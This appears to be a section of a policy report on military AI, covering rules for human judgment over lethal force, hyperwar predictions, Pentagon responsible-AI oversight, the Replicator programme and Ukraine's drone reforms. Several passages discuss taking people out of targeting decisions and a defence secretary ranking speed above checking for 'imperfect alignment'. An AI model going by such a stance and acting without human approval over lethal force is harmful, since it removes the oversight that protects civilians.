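| What a rule might require | What it would rule out | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| People stay responsible for the use of force | Almost nothing now in use | Hardly anyone |
| A person can always stop the weapon after launch | Missiles that nobody can recall, and drones that attack after losing their link | The United States, Russia and Ukraine |
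| A person approves each target | Phalanx in automatic mode, and Ukraine's tests in Crimea | Navies with automatic guns as well |
| A person checks each target against independent evidence | The 20-second approvals described in Gaza, and probably the strike on Minab | Any force that strikes hundreds of targets a day |

A vague rule is easy for governments to keep. Rejecting any human role would offend a government's own public and many allies, but requiring "appropriate" judgment still lets it buy almost any weapon it wants. Armed forces can also keep the same phrase as their weapons change, without reopening the argument every time a drone gets new software. This probably helps explain why the American wording has survived since 2012, and why the Senate's defence bill would put it into law.

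The same flexibility makes the rule hard to break and therefore hard to enforce. An officer who approves a target after two seconds has exercised some judgment, and critics can't point to an agreed minimum. Anthropic's clause was narrower than most diplomatic language. Within weeks of the Pentagon's demand to remove it, the two sides were fighting over it publicly, although both said they wanted humans involved.

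Governments can agree on precise terms when they give up little by doing so. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. Many armed forces do want the option of letting machines decide on conventional drone strikes, so diplomats are likely to find it much harder to agree on what a person must do before a strike.

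Even vague promises help critics question the military. Because of Admiral Cooper's promise about Iran, members of Congress can ask who made the final decision at Minab and what that person had seen. Asking this would be harder if the military had promised only that its weapons would be reliable.

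## Do faster decisions make institutions change faster?

The United States has kept its standard of "appropriate" human judgment since 2012, while software has taken over much of the work around the approval step. If fast machines sped up the institutions that use them, the rule might have changed more. However, "speed" can refer to how quickly a force makes a single targeting decision, adopts a technology, or revises its rules and organisation, or to how quickly society changes what it accepts.

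| What changes | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A step in one targeting decision | Software recommends a weapon in an Air Force trial | Under ten seconds |
| Use of a technology | Maven, from its start in 2017 to the opening of the Iran war | About nine years |
| Rules and organisation | The US autonomy directive, from first issue to reissue | Just over ten years |
| Social norms | Public support for autonomous weapons | Unknown, because the polls asked different questions |

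The examples are only roughly comparable. For instance, Maven's first algorithms reached troops within a year, so its adoption has no single end date. Still, ten years is about 32 million times as long as ten seconds, so choosing different examples would not close the gap.

Norms and rules can also collapse very quickly without machines getting any faster. The United States went to war with Germany in 1917 partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and in 1930 it signed a treaty against the practice. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japan.

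### How speed could spread

Competition is the most obvious way for faster decisions to make institutions change faster. If one side keeps winning because its software is faster, the other has to copy it or lose. But the losing side has to recognize that speed was the reason, which is hard when neither side can tell which mode the other's weapons were in. In peacetime, there may be no defeats to learn from, so leaders act on what they expect a rival to do, with little evidence to limit those expectations.

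A force might also learn faster because it strikes more often. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits a site that should have been on the no-strike list, and a force wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such mistake before it reviews its rules. It has to assess about 3,000 strikes. At 100 strikes a day, this takes 30 days. If headquarters then needs 60 days to agree on a new rule, the whole cycle takes 90 days. At 1,000 strikes a day, the force reaches 3,000 strikes in three days, but the cycle still takes 63 days.

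In this example, targeting becomes ten times as fast, but rule-making only about 1.4 times as fast. By the time its new rule arrives, the faster force will have hit about 63 wrong sites, compared with nine for the slower one. Rule-making speeds up even this much only if staff assess every strike. If they can assess only 50 a day, they need 60 days to gather the evidence at either pace. Four months after Minab, commanders had reportedly still not ordered the full intelligence review, so the delay there had little to do with a shortage of evidence.

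Cheaper drones are a third way to speed up institutional change. A unit can try things with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars that nobody would risk with a Reaper. But a lower price may not shorten the buying process. If enemy jammers defeat a drone's radio after three months and a purchase takes twelve, every drone arrives nine months out of date.

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that military innovations spread more slowly when they require a lot of money or organisational change. Small drones are cheap, but they may still spread slowly because a force that wants thousands of them needs new pilots, repair shops, radio frequencies and training grounds, and somebody has to give up staff and budget to provide them.

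### Predictions of a war too fast for people

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, described "hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They expected AI to take people almost entirely out of Boyd's loop, cutting the time between observing and acting to nearly nothing. An armed force that still relied on people for each decision would then lose before it could react. If they are right, forces have to reorganise in advance, because such a war would leave no time to do it.

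Some Chinese military writers have made a similar prediction. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, collected their work in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), named for a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army college, expected that commanders would then have to hand most decisions to machines.

These were essays by individual officers and scholars, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do. China's armed forces also have conflicting incentives. Military newspapers have for years published complaints that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions, which makes decision-support software attractive. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the military and already distrusts its generals, so it may not want to rely on software that nobody can discipline.

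The Phalanx naval gun has been able to fire without human approval since 1980, but the Pentagon issued its first general policy on autonomy in weapons only in 2012. That 32-year gap seems to be evidence against the hyperwar argument that machine speed by itself forces institutions to change.

Allen and Husain could answer that Phalanx was a single gun that a navy could install without changing much else, whereas autonomous drones affect almost every branch of a force. That is a good answer, but it explains the change by how many branches a technology affects rather than by its speed. A slow technology that affected every branch, such as the truck, would also force a reorganisation.

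Over a long enough period, war will probably force military institutions to adapt, because slow forces will lose and others will learn from their defeats. But major powers rarely fight each other, and weaker enemies may not exploit a slow bureaucracy enough for anyone to notice the problem.

### Why faster machines may leave organisations slow

Boyd is a surprising source of arguments against the hyperwar thesis. In his last sketch of the loop, from the mid-1990s, orientation, which includes culture, past experience and the analysis of new information, shapes what people observe, decide and do. If a force misunderstands its situation, faster software will lead it to the wrong decisions sooner. The commanders who planned the first day in Iran acted quickly on a target list that still described a school as part of a military base.

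Boyd also cared about tempo, and an advocate of speed might say that a force finds out it was wrong by acting sooner. That holds if the result of each action gets back to the people who maintain the list. Software could help by sending a damage report to every analyst who uses the same database. But leaders have to want those reports to circulate, and faster targeting gives them no particular reason to.

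By contrast, Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that armed forces that adopt AI should need more people who can set goals and weigh consequences. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, and prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. A decision also needs data and judgment, and by judgment they mean a view of what matters and how much. As prediction gets easier, data and judgment become more valuable, much as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Enemies will also try to corrupt the data and confuse the judgment, so wars may get longer and messier instead of faster.

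One reply is that software now does some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay called judgment. For example, an AI agent can decide which of two reports to believe, a harder task than labelling a picture. A person still has to tell it how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a rocket launcher. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore holds for the hardest decisions, but it applies to fewer routine ones than it did in 2022.

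Institutions don't always invest in what has become more valuable, which is a more awkward problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory. The Pentagon reportedly cut the staff who prevent civilian harm shortly before it began approving targets at a record pace. Goldfarb and Lindsay could say that Minab showed why the cuts were a mistake. Their theory would then explain what a sensible force should do, but it may not predict well what real forces do.

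The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that organisations limit how fast AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of better models, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations slowly rearrange their work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

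The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so applying it here is an extrapolation. War can remove several of the constraints on change that it describes. Soldiers in combat do not wait for regulatory approval, and a commander who fears defeat may accept an error rate that would bankrupt a hospital. Digital tools also spread faster than electric motors once the computers and connections are in place. But armed forces have some constraints that companies lack, such as secrecy rules that stop one unit's software from reading another's data.

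### What the Pentagon has changed

The US autonomy directive is weaker evidence that institutions are speeding up than it may first appear. The Pentagon took just over ten years to reissue it, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. But the 90 days was a deadline for writing a new edition, not the time between editions. It is fairer to compare the ten years with the three years and four months between the reissue and Trump's order.

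Neither revision seems to have been driven much by the speed of targeting. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reports that Pentagon leaders still considered the original directive fundamentally sound and thought it needed some tweaks after a decade. The 2026 order cites the rapid progress of AI. CSIS notes that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, which could matter more than its 90-day deadline. The Pentagon has missed that deadline, or at least has published nothing so far.

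The Pentagon's problems with its own data follow a similar pattern. CSET, a centre at Georgetown, considers them the main obstacle to faster planning tools. In May 2021 the department told its components to maintain catalogues of their data. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls it, cited that order and gave them 30 days to deliver the catalogues.

This second order has stronger enforcement. An office that refuses to share data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The same strategy states that "speed wins" and requires monthly reports on how fast the leading AI projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. This is some evidence that faster decisions make institutions change faster, since quick software seems to have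 made senior officials less patient with slow data. It also shows that officials can leave an order unenforced for more than four years.

### The office that was supposed to check

In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published a review of the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI. The department had authorised ten posts for the office in 2023. Eisner reports that three were filled in February 2026 and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The department had 378 AI projects that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, or 126 for each person in the office, compared with 38 if all ten posts were filled. These ratios are only a rough measure of workload, because the office mostly writes guidance and does not review every project.

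A 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for putting the Pentagon's principles into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of them remained unfinished by April 2026. The council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance for generative AI. New technology had therefore slowed this part of the institution by giving three people more to do.

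GAO also surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops had it. Ten people cannot represent the whole department, and some projects were at an early stage.

The audit fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow organisations, but it fits just as well with leaders putting speed ahead of checking for misalignment. In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If he believes this, he has little reason to hire seven more people to do that checking. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

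Offices that promise speed have had an easier time. In the summer, Hegseth created a manager for all unmanned systems who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". This is almost exactly the argument for transmission, and the spokesperson is also trying to make it come true. If that effort succeeds, it may speed up buying much more than checking.

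This may not be a trend, because adoption has also been delayed. A 2024 evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue with both its AI policy and the plan for carrying out its adoption strategy. The Pentagon seems to have reorganised the office faster than the office has finished its work. It set up the office's predecessor in 2018, replaced it in 2022, and made the new office report to a different official in August 2025.

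### Replicator and the new drone command

The Replicator programme was a direct attempt to speed up adoption. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. She wanted to accelerate the "too-slow shift" towards weapons that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the Replicator programme to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. Experts told him that faster data processing would inevitably push people into supervisory roles. But Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said the department was still struggling to adopt the previous breakthrough in machine learning.

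Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Press accounts attributed the shortfall to unreliable systems, high prices, slow production, and the difficulty of finding software that could coordinate drones from different makers. None of them reported that slow human approval of targets was a problem. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group linked to its special operations command. Replicator failed mainly by its own standard, since it got some weapons to troops sooner than an ordinary programme might have.

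On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The stated problem is that the acquisition system lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), so the concern is again the speed of buying, not the speed of targeting.

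The team building the command aims to have it in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Its timetable, which Vincent obtained, calls for talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December 2026 and a nominee to lead it by 7 January. Creating a new combatant command requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one in time, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

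A year is quick for a large bureaucracy, but not unusually so. The Pentagon ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began operating 11 months later. But it started as part of another command and became a full combatant command only in 2018. If the drone command follows the same course, it could meet its target date and still take most of a decade to gain the powers that Hegseth described.

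Support may be stronger this time because senators had already proposed a robot warfare command in June, more than three months before Hegseth's announcement (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, still expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to face a long process.

Hegseth's team calls itself Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army with what he described as a new technology, the longbow. But English archers had already used the longbow to beat the French at Crécy in 1346, and in 1363 the king ordered men to practise archery on holidays because it took years to train a good archer. The longbow is therefore a very good example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

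### Ukraine's faster institutions

Ukraine is the best evidence that military organisations can change quickly. In February 2024 President Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate service for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which had its own commander by June. From early 2025 the Defence Ministry sent money straight to brigades so they could choose and buy their own drones. When a new jammer stops a unit's drones from working, the unit can tell the manufacturer the same day, and small workshops often change a radio or an antenna within weeks.

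The most unusual reform is a points system for confirmed hits. A unit uploads video of a strike, and once staff verify the hit, the unit earns points to spend on equipment in an online market called Brave1. In spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, and a heavy Vampire drone cost 43. Manufacturers can see what successful units order, so good designs get more orders without a ministry first having to write a requirement.

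The ministry can also change what thousands of crews look for by changing the points each target earns, and few armies have been able to revise their incentives as quickly. In 2025 it raised the reward for killing a soldier from six points to 12. It awarded about ten times as many for capturing one, because Ukraine could exchange prisoners.

The points may also affect the human decision to strike. A pilot who doubts a target now has a reason to ignore those doubts, since turning away earns nothing. But units need video to earn points, which favours drones that keep their link, or at least a second drone to watch. An autonomous munition that hits something unseen behind the front earns its unit no points.

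Decentralised buying also has drawbacks. Units end up with many incompatible models, and the best crews get the most equipment while weaker ones, who may hold more dangerous parts of the front, get less. Ukraine's official position on human approval has changed far less than its purchasing.

### Whether machines or danger drove the reforms

Machine decisions are unlikely to have caused these reforms, because human pilots still flew most Ukrainian drones when the new service, the direct purchases and the points system appeared. The first reported combat tests of drones that choose their own targets were small or came later. Electronic warfare changed quickly, but mostly through people adjusting radios and jammers in response to each other.

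The adoption of Ukraine's Delta system is close to a natural experiment. Volunteers and officers had been developing the software for years before 2022, while Ukraine fought a limited war in the Donbas. The government formally approved it for all the defence forces in February 2023, a year after Russia's full invasion. The software had certainly improved by then, but Ukraine's need for it had grown more.

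| Case | Who mostly decided on drone strikes | Danger | Pace of institutional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2014 to 2021 | People | Limited war | Slow, with volunteers well ahead of the ministry |
| Ukraine, 2022 to 2025 | People | National survival | New service, purchasing rules and rewards within about three years |
| Russia, 2022 to 2025 | People | Major war, but not national survival | Separate drone force by late 2025 |
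| United States, 2023 to 2025 | People, with fast software | No comparable threat | Replicator missed its target |

Danger predicts the pace of change in these cases better than software does. But Russia created a separate drone force about a year and a half after Ukraine did, even though it was not at risk of being conquered. Fighting an enemy who adapts every few weeks may therefore be enough to speed up change, even without a threat to national survival. Four cases are too few to separate the two causes, and the countries differ in many other ways. Ukraine had a large technology industry, cheap Chinese components and private donations, and a severe shortage of artillery shells in the winter of 2023 to 2024 gave its army a strong reason to try drones instead.

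Armies can learn from wars they aren't in, but they do so much more slowly than the armies fighting them. In July 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let American colonels buy small drones for their own units, somewhat as Ukrainian brigades do.

Machine speed could still make institutions change faster later. If most drones run on software, a force can update them all overnight, and whoever approves the updates will come under pressure to keep up. There is little evidence of this so far.

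### Effects outside the armed forces

There is very little evidence that faster targeting decisions have changed wider society. Cheap drones have changed daily life in parts of Ukraine. In Kherson, people have hung nets over roads to catch them, and in 2025 a UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians there were crimes against humanity. But faster decisions didn't cause these changes. Pilots flew the drones and followed people through a camera, and their slow decisions were part of what made the attacks horrifying.

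Some politicians have responded to military AI by trying to preserve an old norm instead of replacing it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Lawmakers may see less need to write a norm down while nobody can break it. Faster machines could therefore make the rule on human responsibility more explicit, and perhaps harder to change.

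Financial markets are a better test because they have used fast machines for longer. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse. Five weeks later, regulators approved automatic five-minute pauses in the trading of individual shares. In 2012, they ordered a complete record of all trades, which the industry took about a decade to build.

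So a failure at machine speed can produce a new rule within weeks, at least when everyone sees it happen and the remedy is simple. The remedy here was to make the machines wait. Regulators could impose it because they had authority over every trader on the exchange, but no one has such authority over both sides in a war.
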